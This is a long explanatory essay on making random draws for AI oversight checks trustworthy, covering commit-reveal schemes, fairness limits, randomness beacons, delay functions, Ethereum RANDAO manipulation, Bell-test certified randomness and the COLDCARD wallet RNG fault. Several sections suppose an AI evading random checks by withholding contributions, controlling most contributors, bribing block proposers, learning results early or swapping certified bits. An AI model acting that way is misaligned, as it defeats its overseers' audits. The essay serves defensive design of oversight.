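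Alice therefore has an information-theoretic guarantee that Bob's guess is blind, but Bob has only a computational guarantee that Alice can't change her number. Blum used 160-digit products, assumed that nobody could factor one within five years, and set a five-year limit on disputes. Computers have since factored much longer numbers.

Modern schemes usually use a hash instead. Each party picks a long random string, publishes its hash, waits for everyone else's hash, and then reveals the string. The result is the XOR of all the strings. The strings have to be long because anyone can hash 0 and 1 to see which matches a commitment to a single bit. Each hash should also cover its owner's name. Otherwise, one of two parties could copy the other's hash and later the string, which would make the XOR zero every time.

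Two parties who can only exchange messages must rely on some computational assumption to flip a coin. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev) cites a proof by Impagliazzo and Luby that even Blum's kind of coin flip requires *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that any exist.

### What a party gains by refusing

A commitment stops a party from changing its contribution, but not from withholding it. The last party to reveal knows the result before anyone else, and can withhold its contribution by claiming that its connection failed. Suppose a refusal forces a redraw, and a last party that can refuse once wants to avoid a check that has a 5% chance of being drawn. It faces a check only if both draws come up "check", which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

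Going ahead without the missing contribution is no better, because the party can then choose between the result with its contribution and the result without it. The probability that both results are "check" is again 0.25%. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) randomises the order in which parties reveal, so no party can plan to be last, although one of them will still reveal last.

Blum dealt with refusals by having Alice and Bob sign their messages, so that a court can force either of them to finish if they dislike the result. No court could act quickly enough for an oversight scheme, but the scheme can often count every refusal as a check instead. An AI that wants to avoid checks then gains nothing by refusing. One honest contributor is again enough to keep a 6% check rate from falling, even if the AI controls all the others, as long as the commitments are secure. The AI can still cause extra checks,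 and might do so to exhaust the reviewers.

This rule only works if the operators know which outcome the AI wants to avoid. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two reviewers will read a report. The AI may prefer either of them, and if the operators don't know which, they can't choose a safe default.

### Cleve's limit for two parties

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no two-party protocol can solve this problem completely. Suppose a protocol has r rounds, always gives two honest parties the same bit, and requires an honest party to output a bit even if the other quits. Then one party can bias the other's bit by at least 1/(8r + 2) just by choosing when to quit.

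At every point in the protocol, each party has a default bit that it would output if the other quit at that moment. Before any messages, the two defaults are independent, so if they are fair they agree half the time. By the end they always agree. The probability of agreement therefore rises from 50% to 100% over 2r steps, as the parties take turns updating their defaults, so at least one step must raise it by 1/(4r) or more. A party that has just updated its default has information that the other party's default doesn't yet reflect. If the new default is the bit it wants, it sends one more message so that the other party can update too, and then quits. Otherwise, it quits immediately and leaves the other party with the old default. Cleve showed that at least one strategy of this kind, or quitting at the very start, achieves the stated bias.

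With 100 rounds, the bias is at least 0.12 percentage points. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 125,000 rounds. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the cheater only has to follow the protocol and decide when to stop.

For more than twenty years, the best protocol known repeated Blum's coin flip r times and took the majority. A cheater who quits can change one vote, and that vote decides the result with probability roughly 1/√r. Moran and colleagues reduced the bias to at most 1/(4r − c), where c is a constant, which is about twice Cleve's minimum. With 10,000 rounds, the bias falls from about 1 percentage point to about 0.0025 percentage points.

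Their protocol has a secret round, chosen at random. Before that round, the two parties receive independent random bits. From then on, both receive the same bit, which is the result. If one party quits, the other outputs the last bit it received. A cheater gains only by quitting in the secret round, and it can't recognise that round because the real result looks like any other random bit. The parties can use cryptography to set up the protocol without an outsider to choose the round, but the guarantee then holds only against a cheater with limited computing power.

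### Larger groups and the honest majority

Cleve's limit also applies to groups in which half the members may cheat, because one person could simulate all the cheaters and another all the honest members, turning the group's protocol into a two-party one. Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Coin Flipping*, study groups in which any number of members may cheat. For more than two decades, the best protocol for such groups dated from 1985, and its bias falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

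Moran and colleagues note that a group with an honest majority can flip a completely fair coin efficiently if it has a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone. Secret sharing makes this possible. Suppose five parties each split their contribution into five pieces and give one to each member, so that any three pieces reveal the contribution and any two reveal nothing. To do this, each party can pick a random parabola whose height at 0 is its contribution, and give each member the parabola's height at a different nonzero point. Three points determine a parabola, but two leave every height at 0 equally likely, provided the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime.

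If one party later refuses to reveal its contribution, any three others can reconstruct it, so the party gains nothing by refusing. Complete protocols also make each party prove that its pieces are consistent with one another. The draw is fair if two of the five parties cheat, but three cheaters can reconstruct the honest contributions as soon as they receive the pieces, before choosing their own.

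Secret sharing needs private channels. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and colleagues, 2025) studies a harsher setting, in which every message is public and the adversary has unlimited computing power, so commitments are useless. The adversary picks the bad players in advance, coordinates them, and has them speak last in every round. No protocol in this setting works if half or more of the players are bad, however many rounds it has.

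Even a small minority can control a short protocol. In a one-round protocol where each of ℓ players sends one bit, some set of about ℓ / log ℓ bad players can push the result towards at least one of the two outcomes. The best known such protocol withstands about ℓ / (log ℓ)² bad players. Both formulas leave out constant factors.

More rounds help. Write log^(k) ℓ for the result of taking the logarithm k times, so that log^(2) ℓ is log log ℓ. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that in any k-round protocol, about

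ℓ / log^(k) ℓ

bad players can force one of the outcomes with a probability of at least 99%. For k of 2 or more, they also constructed a protocol that withstands about

ℓ / (log ℓ × (log^(k) ℓ)²).

For 65,536 players, the first formula gives 4,096 bad players in one round and 16,384 in two. The construction's two-round version withstands only about 256 bad players at this size, the same as the best one-round protocol. It outperforms that protocol only in larger groups.

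A protocol with one-bit messages needs at least log* ℓ rounds, minus a constant, to withstand a fixed share of bad players, such as 1%. Here ℓ is the number of players, and log* ℓ is the number of times one has to take the logarithm, starting from ℓ, before the result is 1 or less. It grows very slowly, reaching only 4 for 65,536 players. The best known protocols come close to this minimum number of rounds by using longer messages.

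Most joint draws have only a few parties, and the unknown constants make these formulas nearly useless for groups that small. The limit of one half has no unknown constant and applies to groups of any size.

### Which parties count as separate

These results depend on how many parties the adversary controls, so five copies of one AI model count as one party. If one copy would withhold a contribution to avoid a check, the others probably would too, even without communicating. We also can't rely on copies to pick independent numbers. In the *Bongard* experiment, even models from different developers nearly all gave the same number for a die roll, so the XOR of two such contributions is almost always zero.

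A machine that the AI can reach also counts as the AI's, whoever owns it. Suppose a draw has seven contributors: three members of staff, two copies of the AI, and two servers that the AI maintains. On paper, no participant has more than two contributions, but the AI controls a majority, four of the seven. If the staff all use software that the AI wrote to make their contributions, it may control all seven.

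An honest majority is hard to guarantee when an AI does much of an organisation's computing. A draw that triggers a check whenever a contributor refuses to reveal their contribution needs only one contributor outside the AI's reach. This could be a person who rolls dice to generate a string, calculates the commitment on an offline computer and keeps the string on paper until the reveal.

### Beacons and timing

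Operators can also use a source of randomness outside their organisation. A *randomness beacon* publishes fresh random values at fixed times for anyone to use. The AI can read them too, so a draw should only cover actions it took before the value was published. For example, a value published at noon can select from the reports that an AI submitted that morning. If it also selects from the afternoon's reports, the AI can know in advance which ones will be selected, however fair the value is. For the same reason, operators can't use a beacon to choose the date of an unannounced inspection unless they combine its value with a secret.

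Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, distinguishes freshness from unpredictability. Yesterday's beacon value is no longer fresh, even if nobody could have predicted it before its release. Brandão also stresses that a publicly auditable draw needs an exact, deterministic procedure for using the value. Without one, someone could choose how to interpret the value after seeing it, as language models did with the digits of a clock in *Value Leakage*.

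NIST, the US standards agency, runs a prototype randomness beacon. According to its page *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the beacon publishes 512 bits every 60 seconds, with a time stamp, a signature and the hash of the previous value. The chain of hashes prevents even NIST from changing an old value unnoticed. NIST describes the service as a beta version and warns against using its values as secret keys.

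Users of a randomness beacon run by one operator have to trust that operator not to look at values early, leak them or choose them. NIST's reference design reduces the need to trust any one device by combining at least two random number generators. The signatures and hashes that protect the record give only a computational guarantee.

Kelsey described another precaution in 2014. The beacon's official result is a hash of the whole message, including a signature from a separate device that never gives out its key. An intruder who took over the main computer could therefore test possible results only as fast as that device could sign messages. If it made ten signatures a second, the intruder could test 600 results in a minute, enough to control about nine of the 512 bits. This keeps the intruder from choosing the whole value, but avoiding a check that has a 6% chance of happening would still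 take only about one attempt.

Combining beacons from different operators would help prevent any one party from deciding the outcome. Under NIST's draft format, each message commits to the random value that the next one will reveal. Someone who combines these values from NIST's beacon and another, such as the quantum beacon in Colorado, knows that neither operator chose its value after seeing the other's. An operator could still claim a technical failure and publish nothing, so the rules of the draw have to cover a missing value.

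### drand's shared signature

drand spreads the work of a single beacon over many operators. SecurityWeek describes the best-known group of operators, the League of Entropy, as a network of beacons that builds on NIST's project. They share one secret signing key, split into pieces in much the same way as the parabola above. In each round, every operator uses its piece to sign an agreed message, such as the round number. drand's documentation defines a threshold, the number of operators needed to produce a value. Once that many have signed, anyone can combine their partial signatures into a complete one and hash it to get the random value.

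Only one valid signature exists for each key and message, so the operators can't choose the value. But a group of operators large enough to meet the threshold can work together to calculate future values early. With 20 operators and a threshold of 11, an AI that reached 11 of them could learn the values early but not change them. An AI that reached ten could stop the beacon, because the remaining ten would be one short of the threshold. If the rules then called for a redraw from another source, stopping the beacon would also give the AI influence over the outcome.

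The guarantee is computational and relies on elliptic curves. Anyone who could solve the hard problem on a drand network's curve could work out the secret key from the public key and then calculate every future value. The companies that announced new cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 didn't name the algorithms, so for now operators can't be sure that drand's curves are unaffected.

### Delay functions

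Another approach is to prevent anyone from calculating the result until it is too late to withhold a contribution. *Verifiable delay functions*, which Boneh, Bonneau, Bünz and Fisch defined in 2018, take a long time to compute even with many processors, but are quick to check. The contributors publish their values openly, and the result is the delay function applied to all the values together. If the last mover has one minute to respond before contributions close, and the function takes an hour on the fastest known hardware, the last mover would have to compute it 60 times faster than that hardware to learn whether to withhold its value.

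A common design starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large N, and repeats this millions of times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors barely help. Starting from 2 with N = 77, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

But anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings of 2 give 2^1024. With these two primes, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 30 steps, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 30, so the answer is 2^4, or 16. Users of such a function have to trust that nobody knows the factors of N, has found another shortcut, or has built much faster hardware. These are computational assumptions, and an AI that designs chips or discovers new mathematics could undermine them. A delay function also doesn't keep the result secret after someone has calculated it, so the AI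 must finish its work before it could learn the result.

### How far Ethereum's RANDAO can be manipulated

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, runs a beacon called *RANDAO* that has no delay function. The beacon determines who earns money, so researchers have studied how much its last movers can gain. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, grouped into epochs of 32. In each slot, one participant may propose a block of transactions. Participants put up money as a stake, and their chance of selection is proportional to their stake.

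Each Ethereum block proposer signs the current epoch number, and the protocol XORs the hash of this signature into a running random value. The signature has only one valid form, so the proposer can't choose its contribution. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) explains that the proposer can only publish the block or withhold it and lose the reward. Someone who controls the last k slots of an epoch can therefore choose among 2^k final values. The final value determines the proposers for the epoch after next.

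Alpturer and Weinberg calculated the best strategy for an adversary trying to propose as many blocks as possible. With 5% of the stake, it can get 5.048% of the slots, and with 20% it can get 20.68%. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, in *Forking the RANDAO*, found that an adversary could roughly double this gain by also pushing honest participants' blocks out of the chain. They found no statistically significant evidence of such manipulation in Ethereum's records.

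That is only limited reassurance, because deliberate withholding can look like a network failure. The withheld signature stays secret, so outsiders can't calculate the result the proposer avoided.

The averages also understate how much influence someone can have over one particular draw. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, summarising *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025), reports that participants with 33% of the stake could win one chosen slot with 99.5% probability if they worked together for several epochs. They would first gain control of slots near the end of an epoch, then use them to get similar slots in later epochs.

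A random check has the same weakness. Suppose an operator uses the value at the end of an epoch to check each item with probability 6%, and an adversary with 20% of the stake wants to protect one item. The adversary can't control the result in the 80% of epochs where somebody else has the last slot. In the other 20%, it has at least two values to choose from, and the chance that both lead to a check is 0.36%. Overall, the check rate falls to about 4.9%, just below the 5% threshold in the earlier example. But the adversary knows in advance which epochs will end with its own slot. If it cheats only in those, it faces a check at most 0.36% of the time. An AI might not need its own stake, since it could pay whoever has the last slot to withhold a block.

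Anyone who relies on RANDAO therefore has to trust that nobody with an interest in the draw controls the last slots or can bribe those who do. They also have to trust that forging the signatures is computationally infeasible, because someone who could forge them could predict other participants' contributions.

*RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) studies how the gains from manipulation depend on what the blocks are worth. When every block earns the same reward, an adversary with 35% of the stake can increase its income by about 6%. If five or more blocks in a row earn a large bonus, the gain rises to about 14%. The bonus is hypothetical, but it shows that manipulation is more profitable when certain results are especially valuable.

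The same paper finds that longer epochs reduce the gains, and that sufficiently large penalties for missing the last slots can make honest behaviour close to optimal. Another proposal, *Unpredictable RANDAO*, would replace the single proposer's signature with one that a committee produces jointly. Someone who controlled the last five slots would then have six possible values to choose from instead of 32. Even a choice between two values gives too much influence over a 6% check. Penalties work only if they exceed the adversary's gain, and Ethereum's designers can estimate the value of a block much more easily than an operator can estimate what avoiding a check is worth to an AI.

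## Certifying randomness without trusting the device

No test of the bits alone can prove they are unpredictable, so operators of the sources described so far have to trust whoever built the noise circuit, rolled the dice or ran the beacon. Quantum physics offers a test that needs much less trust. An operator sends random inputs to two separated devices and looks for a pattern of outputs that would be impossible if somebody had fixed the outputs in advance.

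### The Bell test

The physicist John Bell devised the first such test in 1964. In a later version, named CHSH after its inventors Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, each device receives one random bit per round, its *setting*, and returns one bit. The two outputs should differ if both settings are 1 and be equal otherwise. The devices can't exchange messages during the round.

Suppose the maker has loaded both devices, A and B, with an answer for each setting. When A's setting is 0, the devices succeed for both of B's settings only if A's answer equals both of B's answers, so B's two answers must be the same. But when A's setting is 1, A's answer must equal one of B's answers and differ from the other, which is impossible if B's answers are the same. Any set of prepared answers therefore fails for at least one of the four pairs of settings. If all four pairs are equally likely, the average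 success rate can't exceed 75%, even if the maker loads new answers for every round.

*Entangled* particles, whose properties quantum physics links even when they are far apart, can do better. In one common arrangement, each of two entangled photons passes or fails a polarising filter at random, and the chance that both do the same is cos² of the angle between the filters. If A's filter is at 0° or 45° and B's is at 22.5° or −22.5°, the angle between them is 22.5° for three of the four pairs of settings and 67.5° when both settings are 1. The outputs are equal 85.4% of the time in the first three cases and different equally often in the last, so the success rate is 85.4%.

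Physicists usually report a CHSH value, I, which is eight times the average success rate over the four pairs of settings, minus 4. Prepared answers give at most 2. Quantum devices can reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

### From a violation to min-entropy

If an outsider could predict every output, the devices would in effect be using prepared answers, and the CHSH value could not exceed 2. A higher value means that at least some outputs did not exist in advance. Pironio, Acín and colleagues (2009), in *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem*, turned this into a limit on how well anyone could guess. If the devices obey quantum physics, the min-entropy per round is at least

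1 − log₂(1 + √(2 − I²/4)).

This bound is 0 bits when the CHSH value I is 2 and 1 bit when I is 2√2. At the measured value of 2.414, it is about 0.20 bits, so nobody could guess one device's output correctly more than about 87% of the time. A weaker bound, −log₂(3/2 − I/4), assumes only that no signal can pass between the devices during a round, and gives about 0.16 bits at the measured value.

These limits hold whatever is inside the devices, so physicists call the method *device-independent*. Even if a hostile maker builds devices that remember earlier rounds and adapt to them, the devices can't produce a high CHSH value from outputs the maker knows in advance, provided several conditions hold.

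The maker must not know the settings in advance. If it did, it could load a suitable pair of answers for each round, and the devices would pass even though the maker knew every output. Bierhorst, Knill and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals*, call the independence of the settings "ultimately untestable". The settings can still come from a public source if it publishes them after the maker's last contact with the devices.

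The test must also count every round, including those in which a device reports a lost photon. Otherwise, the devices could skip rounds and respond only to settings that suited their prepared answers.

In a review of quantum generators, Galvão, de Lima and colleagues (2026) list the other assumptions behind one of the first protocols. The laboratory must be able to stop the devices from sending messages to each other or to the outside world, and its ordinary computers must be trustworthy. A Bell test can't detect a hidden transmitter that sends out each bit after the round has ended. If the draw has to stay secret, such a transmitter would let the AI know the full result in advance.

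### From 42 bits to a public service

Pironio and colleagues used two charged atoms in separate vacuum chambers about a metre apart, and completed 3,016 rounds in roughly a month. They certified 42 bits with 99% confidence, rather than the roughly 610 that 0.20 bits per round would give, because a high score in such a small sample could be partly luck. They used 6,032 random bits to choose the settings.

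A larger experiment can produce more random bits than it consumes. The operators use the same pair of settings in most rounds and occasionally switch to the others, at times the devices can't predict. The number of random bits the operators need then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, while the certified output grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The atoms were close enough for a light-speed signal to pass between them during a round, so Pironio and colleagues relied on the separate chambers to block communication. Bierhorst and colleagues object that shielding is never complete, because entangling the devices requires an open channel between them. This objection matters little for accidental faults, but it is serious if an AI may have designed the devices.

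Bierhorst and colleagues instead sent entangled photons to two stations so far apart that no signal could carry one station's setting to the other before the outcome there was final. Their best run took at most ten minutes. From 55,110,210 rounds, they extracted 1,024 bits within a statistical distance of 10^−12 of uniform, without assuming that quantum physics is correct. Each round violated the Bell limit only slightly. Choosing the settings used about 110 million random bits, which the NIST beacon would take about five months to supply.

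NIST and the University of Colorado have since turned this kind of experiment into a public beacon called CURBy. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The stations are about 110 metres apart, which light covers in about 370 nanoseconds, and the devices respond within about 260 nanoseconds of receiving their settings. Even if a setting leaks slightly before a device receives it, there are still at least 31 nanoseconds to spare at one station and 49 at the other.

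The experiment runs 250,000 rounds a second for a minute. Computers at the university then try to certify at least 820 bits of min-entropy and extract 512 nearly uniform bits. On average, the data passed the 820-bit threshold after about 11 seconds, so a minute left a wide margin.

In its first 40 days, in late 2023, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or 99.7%. This rate does not reflect downtime, as the Bell test was available for only about 17 hours a day. The refrigerators that cool its detectors have to be paused daily, and requests made during the pause took about seven hours. The beacon published an average of 186 values a day, and during normal operation most took between 3.5 and 5.5 minutes to produce.

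CURBy's public record matters as much to a draw as its physics. The university publishes the rules for analysing the data before the experiment starts. NIST then publishes a hash of the measurements, and the university commits to using the next value from drand, the shared beacon described earlier, as the extractor seed. NIST, the university and drand each keep a hash chain, and the chains include hashes from one another, so rewriting one chain would leave a mismatch in the others. The physicist Peter Brown, quoted in Scimex's *A cheat-proof random number generator*, says that controlling the output undetected would require compromising the measurement records and all the hash chains at several locations.

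Learning a value early would be much easier. Once drand has published the seed, anyone with the raw measurements can calculate the result before CURBy publishes it. An operator who uses CURBy to choose which reports to check should therefore stop accepting reports before drand publishes the seed.

The seed also makes part of the guarantee depend on computational assumptions. The extractor needs about 250,000 seed bits, and the university stretches drand's 512 bits to that length with a hash function. Someone who broke drand's cryptography and controlled the quantum devices could know the seed in advance and choose outputs to suit it.

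### Starting from imperfect settings

A Bell test seems to require the randomness it is supposed to provide, because its settings must be random. *Randomness amplification* avoids this circularity by starting with settings that are only partly random. No fixed function can make fair bits from a single Santha-Vazirani source, but Colbeck and Renner (2011), in *Free randomness can be amplified*, showed that quantum devices can if each bit's probability of being 1 is between 44.2% and 55.8%. Galvão and colleagues report that a 2013 result by Gallego and others extended this in theory to any bias, as long as no bit is completely predictable.

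A small bias in the settings helps a dishonest maker only a little. Suppose each setting has a probability between 49% and 51%, whatever came before. Prepared answers fail for at least one pair of settings, and that pair has a probability of at least 0.49², or about 24%. The average success rate therefore can't exceed 76%, still well below the 85.4% that quantum devices can reach.

A team at ETH Zurich carried out the first device-independent amplification experiment, described in *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, 2024). They entangled two superconducting circuits, joined by a 30-metre link and cooled to within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. They ran 1.34 billion rounds in about nine hours and measured a CHSH value of 2.271, equivalent to a success rate of about 78.4%.

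The analysis allowed each setting's probability to be anywhere from 49.25% to 50.75%. From about 5.4 billion such bits, the team produced 20,431,465 bits within 10^−12 of uniform. Galvão and colleagues give 45 million for the 2026 version. The output remains secret even if an adversary later learns all the settings.

This is a stronger guarantee than an ordinary extractor can give, but it still depends on a limit on the bias of the settings, which the Bell test can't verify. The manufacturer of the setting generators states a bias of less than 0.001 percentage points, far smaller than the analysis allows. But the limit has to hold for every setting, given all the earlier ones, and interference like that in Markettos and Moore's experiment would violate it.

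### Settings from ancient light

Some physicists have worried about a more exotic failure, in which an event in the distant past influenced both the settings and the particles. *Cosmic Bell tests* address this by taking the settings from starlight. *Testing Bell's Inequality with Cosmic Photons* (2013) proposed using quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. For example, a setting could be 0 if a quasar photon arrived in an even microsecond and 1 if it arrived in an odd one.

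*Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars* (2018) reports such a test, which used the colour of light from two quasars to choose the settings. The light from the nearer quasar had left it about 7.8 billion years earlier. The entangled photons still violated the Bell limit, so any past event that arranged the result must have happened at least that long ago, unless something altered the light on the way. No other kind of experiment has pushed that date back so far.

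The test did not certify random bits, because it depended on the detected photons being a fair sample of all the photons. It also offers little extra protection against an AI. The quasar is out of reach, but anyone who controls the telescope and the electronics that turn its light into settings can replace the settings. An ordinary generator in a well-guarded room would work as well for a safety draw.

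### A timed challenge for a quantum computer

Bell tests require control over the distance between two devices, which a customer renting a quantum computer over the internet doesn't have. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) used a time limit instead. The team, led by researchers at the bank JPMorganChase and the quantum computing company Quantinuum, treated the owner of a 56-qubit quantum computer as untrusted.

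The customer sends a randomly generated quantum circuit, and the computer has to return a 56-bit string quickly. Quantum physics makes some strings likelier than others for each circuit. The customer later calculates the ideal probability of each string in a random sample and works out the score

2^56 × (average probability) − 1.

A perfect quantum computer scores about 1, and strings unrelated to the circuits score about 0. Nobody knows how to get a high score quickly on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can get a high score, but theoretical results suggest that it can't do so efficiently without producing random strings.

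The quantum computer took an average of 2.15 seconds per string. Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate each circuit. The team collected 30,010 strings and checked 1,522 of them, which scored 0.32, just above the required 0.3.

Some of the strings behind that score could have been simulated on a classical computer. Liu and colleagues therefore considered a dishonest owner who simulates as many circuits as possible and uses a perfect quantum computer for the rest. With four times Frontier's power, this owner would have a one-in-a-million chance of passing with fewer than 1,297 genuine quantum strings. Counting 55 bits for each of those 1,297 strings, less a small correction, gives the certified total of 71,313 bits.

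The test produced about one bit per second, but checking 1,522 circuits at 100 seconds each would occupy the whole of the Frontier supercomputer for about 42 hours. The team spread the checks over four supercomputers. The strings to check are also chosen by a random draw. If the quantum computer's owner could predict that draw, only the strings to be checked would need to come from a quantum computer.

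The certificate depends on how fast an adversary can simulate the circuits. At the same error level, the certified amount falls to almost nothing against an adversary with six times Frontier's computing power. Liu and colleagues treat a faster simulation method as equivalent to a faster computer, so an AI that privately found a method six times as fast could reduce the certified amount just as much. They note that a method known to both sides would also speed up checking, but an AI has no reason to share one. The algorithms that AI systems discovered in 2026 make a private advance a realistic concern. A method discovered after the test would not reveal the bits, because the time limit would already have passed.

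A follow-up on Quantinuum's newer Helios computer greatly reduced the time available for simulation. Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, sent each 64-qubit circuit in stages and revealed only at the end how the computer should measure its qubits. The answer came back 30 milliseconds later on average. A supercomputer more than about 4,500 kilometres away couldn't have helped, because a signal can't make the round trip in that time. The score rose to 0.586.

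The follow-up also fixed a weakness in how the first experiment handled failures. In that experiment, only 984 of 1,993 batches of circuits succeeded, and the team discarded the rest without affecting the score. An owner who can discard results can influence which ones remain, just as operators can when they redo a draw. In the Helios experiment, every late answer received the worst possible score.

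The Helios team used the quantum output to amplify imperfect randomness, including sources with as little as 0.41 bits of min-entropy per bit. The result assumes that an adversary has at most five times the computing power of the Aurora supercomputer, and its error of one in a thousand is much larger than the ETH Zurich experiment's. The team also acknowledges that it hasn't proved an adversary couldn't do most of the simulation before the last instruction arrives.

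*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) argues that nobody should trust randomness certified this way, for two reasons. The first is that some claims about large quantum circuits are extrapolated from smaller ones. This objection is weak against the two JPMorganChase experiments, which scored strings from full-sized circuits directly. The second is that an adversary could use ordinary simulation to fake evidence of a quantum advantage. This objection is fair, because both experiments rely on unproven limits on simulation.

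Theorists are looking for checks that take less computation. *A Framework for Classical Verification of a Remote Quantum Processor* (2026) gives the customer a secret description of patterns hidden in each circuit, so the customer can easily predict the results. The scheme fails if the computer's owner can work out the secret from the circuit. *Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* (2026) presents a protocol that an ordinary computer can check efficiently, but its proof treats a hash function as a perfectly random function, which no real hash function is. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) addresses a different problem, collusion between the customer and the computer's owner. It adds blockchain timestamps to a circuit test like the one above and assumes that whoever checks the record is honest.

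### What a safety draw gains

A successful Bell test removes the need to trust the maker of the quantum devices, including an AI that helped to design them. The generators that choose the measurement settings also have to meet weaker requirements than they would if a draw used their bits directly. An AI gains nothing by learning the settings after a round has ended, but it could use the bits of an ordinary draw if it learned them that early.

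The rest of the equipment still needs protection. In the ETH Zurich experiment, Kulikov and colleagues had to trust the setting generators, the electronics that recorded the results, and the computers that stored and processed them. The Colorado beacon depends on clocks, cables and distances that the team measured with a tape measure. An AI that controls the recording computer can leave the quantum test alone and replace the certified bits with its own afterward.

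A Bell test also doesn't affect what happens to the bits afterwards. An AI could still add trivial items to the list, persuade someone to repeat the draw, or read the result before finishing its work.

For a secret daily seed, dice are therefore still better than any of these experiments. Device-independent randomness is more useful when the people who rely on a draw can't inspect its source or don't trust each other, such as two governments choosing which data centres to inspect. They could use CURBy without building anything, as long as they agree beforehand which value to use and what to do if it doesn't appear.

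## Checking that the running system uses the intended source

An operator can choose a good source, have a laboratory test it, and still make draws from something else. The program that makes a draw requests random numbers by calling a function, which may get them from the tested source, a forgotten software generator, or a saved copy of old memory. Tests of the source can't detect this because they don't cover the program's connection to it. In July 2026, thieves used a fault of this kind to steal more than $100 million in bitcoin.

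### The COLDCARD wallet

COLDCARD is a *hardware wallet*, a device that creates and stores the secret keys to a person's bitcoin offline. It generates a random number, the *wallet seed*, and calculates all the keys from it, so anyone who can guess the seed can take the bitcoin. Coinkite, the company that makes the device, intended the seed to come from a hardware noise source and to have at least 128 bits of unpredictability.

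In March 2021, Coinkite moved the wallet's cryptography to a new software library. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) explains how this sent requests for wallet seeds to the wrong generator. Developers write the parts of a device's firmware separately, and a program called a *linker* joins them by matching each function call to a function of the same name. The new library called a function named `rng_get`. MicroPython, the programming system that the wallet runs on, already had a function with that name, so the linker connected the library's call to it. That function was a simple software generator for tasks that don't need security. The firmware also contained the code for the hardware generator, but only less important features used it.

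Coinkite's developers had set a MicroPython option to zero, intending to leave out MicroPython's random number code, but zero selected the software generator. The new library had a safeguard meant to stop the build if the hardware generator was switched off, but it checked only whether the option existed, not whether it was set to zero. Engineers at the payments company Block, who investigated the thefts separately, found the same cause and describe it in *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*.

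The software generator started from the device's identification number and clock readings. Coinkite estimates that this left about 40 bits of unpredictability on the older models, or roughly a trillion possible wallet seeds. Newer models also mix in bits from two security chips, and Coinkite estimates about 72 bits for those models. Both estimates are preliminary and assume a thief who has never seen the device.

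According to Block, someone who knew an older device's identification number, clock state and earlier requests for random numbers could calculate the wallet seed exactly. On the newer models, that person would have to try at most 2^32 possibilities, or about 4.3 billion, because the firmware hashes the security chips' output and keeps only four bytes of the result. An AI running on the machine that makes a draw may be able to read the clock and count the requests, so for a draw with the same fault, Block's figures of 0 and 32 bits are more relevant than Coinkite's 40 and 72.

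The thefts began on 29 July 2026. Early the next morning, somebody emptied 1,196 bitcoin addresses in one 41-minute sweep, according to The Block's *Bitcoin losses linked to Coldcard vulnerability grow to $70 million* (2026). On 3 August, Grigera Naón (2026) reported an early estimate of 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million. In November, CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026) gave a slightly lower count of 1,778.84 bitcoin from more than 8,600 addresses, worth about $114 million at the early August price.

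The thieves worked out the keys on their own computers, without touching the devices. Jonathan Goodman says he lost about $1.6 million although his wallet had never been online and was in a safety deposit box (TechSpot, 2026). Isolating a device protects the secrets inside it from being read, but doesn't help if somebody can calculate them from outside.

Wallets whose owners had added at least 50 private dice rolls were not at risk from this fault. Fifty rolls supply about 129 bits of entropy, and one good contribution is enough to make a combined result unpredictable. The dice protected these owners even though they could not have known that the hardware generator was idle. This is good evidence for adding an independent contribution even to a source that appears sound.

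Coinkite released corrected firmware on 31 July. Installing it didn't repair existing wallet seeds, so owners had to generate new ones and move their money. Likewise, an operator who repairs the generator behind a draw must replace every generator seed it produced while faulty.

### Why the reviews missed it

COLDCARD's source code was public throughout, but CoinLab reports that Coinkite's postmortem lists at least 15 independent reviews between 2021 and 2026 that missed the fault. According to Coinkite, existing review had confirmed that the firmware contained the code for the hardware generator, but had not confirmed which generator the wallet seeds came from. The developer who wrote the hardware code says that most of the device's randomness came from "a PRNG that I didn't know was actually in the source code base". A PRNG, or pseudorandom number generator, is deterministic.

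If the 15 reviews had been independent and each had a one-in-five chance of finding the fault, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been about 3.5%. Either most of the reviews didn't cover the path from the generator to the wallet seed, or the reviewers shared the assumption that the hardware code was in use. More reviews of the same kind would probably have added little.

COLDCARD also had *reproducible builds*, which let anyone compile the public source code and compare the result with the firmware the company ships. According to Coldcard's published project history, these began with version 4.0.0, which Block identifies as the first release with the fault. A reproducible build can expose a maker who secretly ships different code, but here the shipped firmware matched the public code, and both contained the fault.

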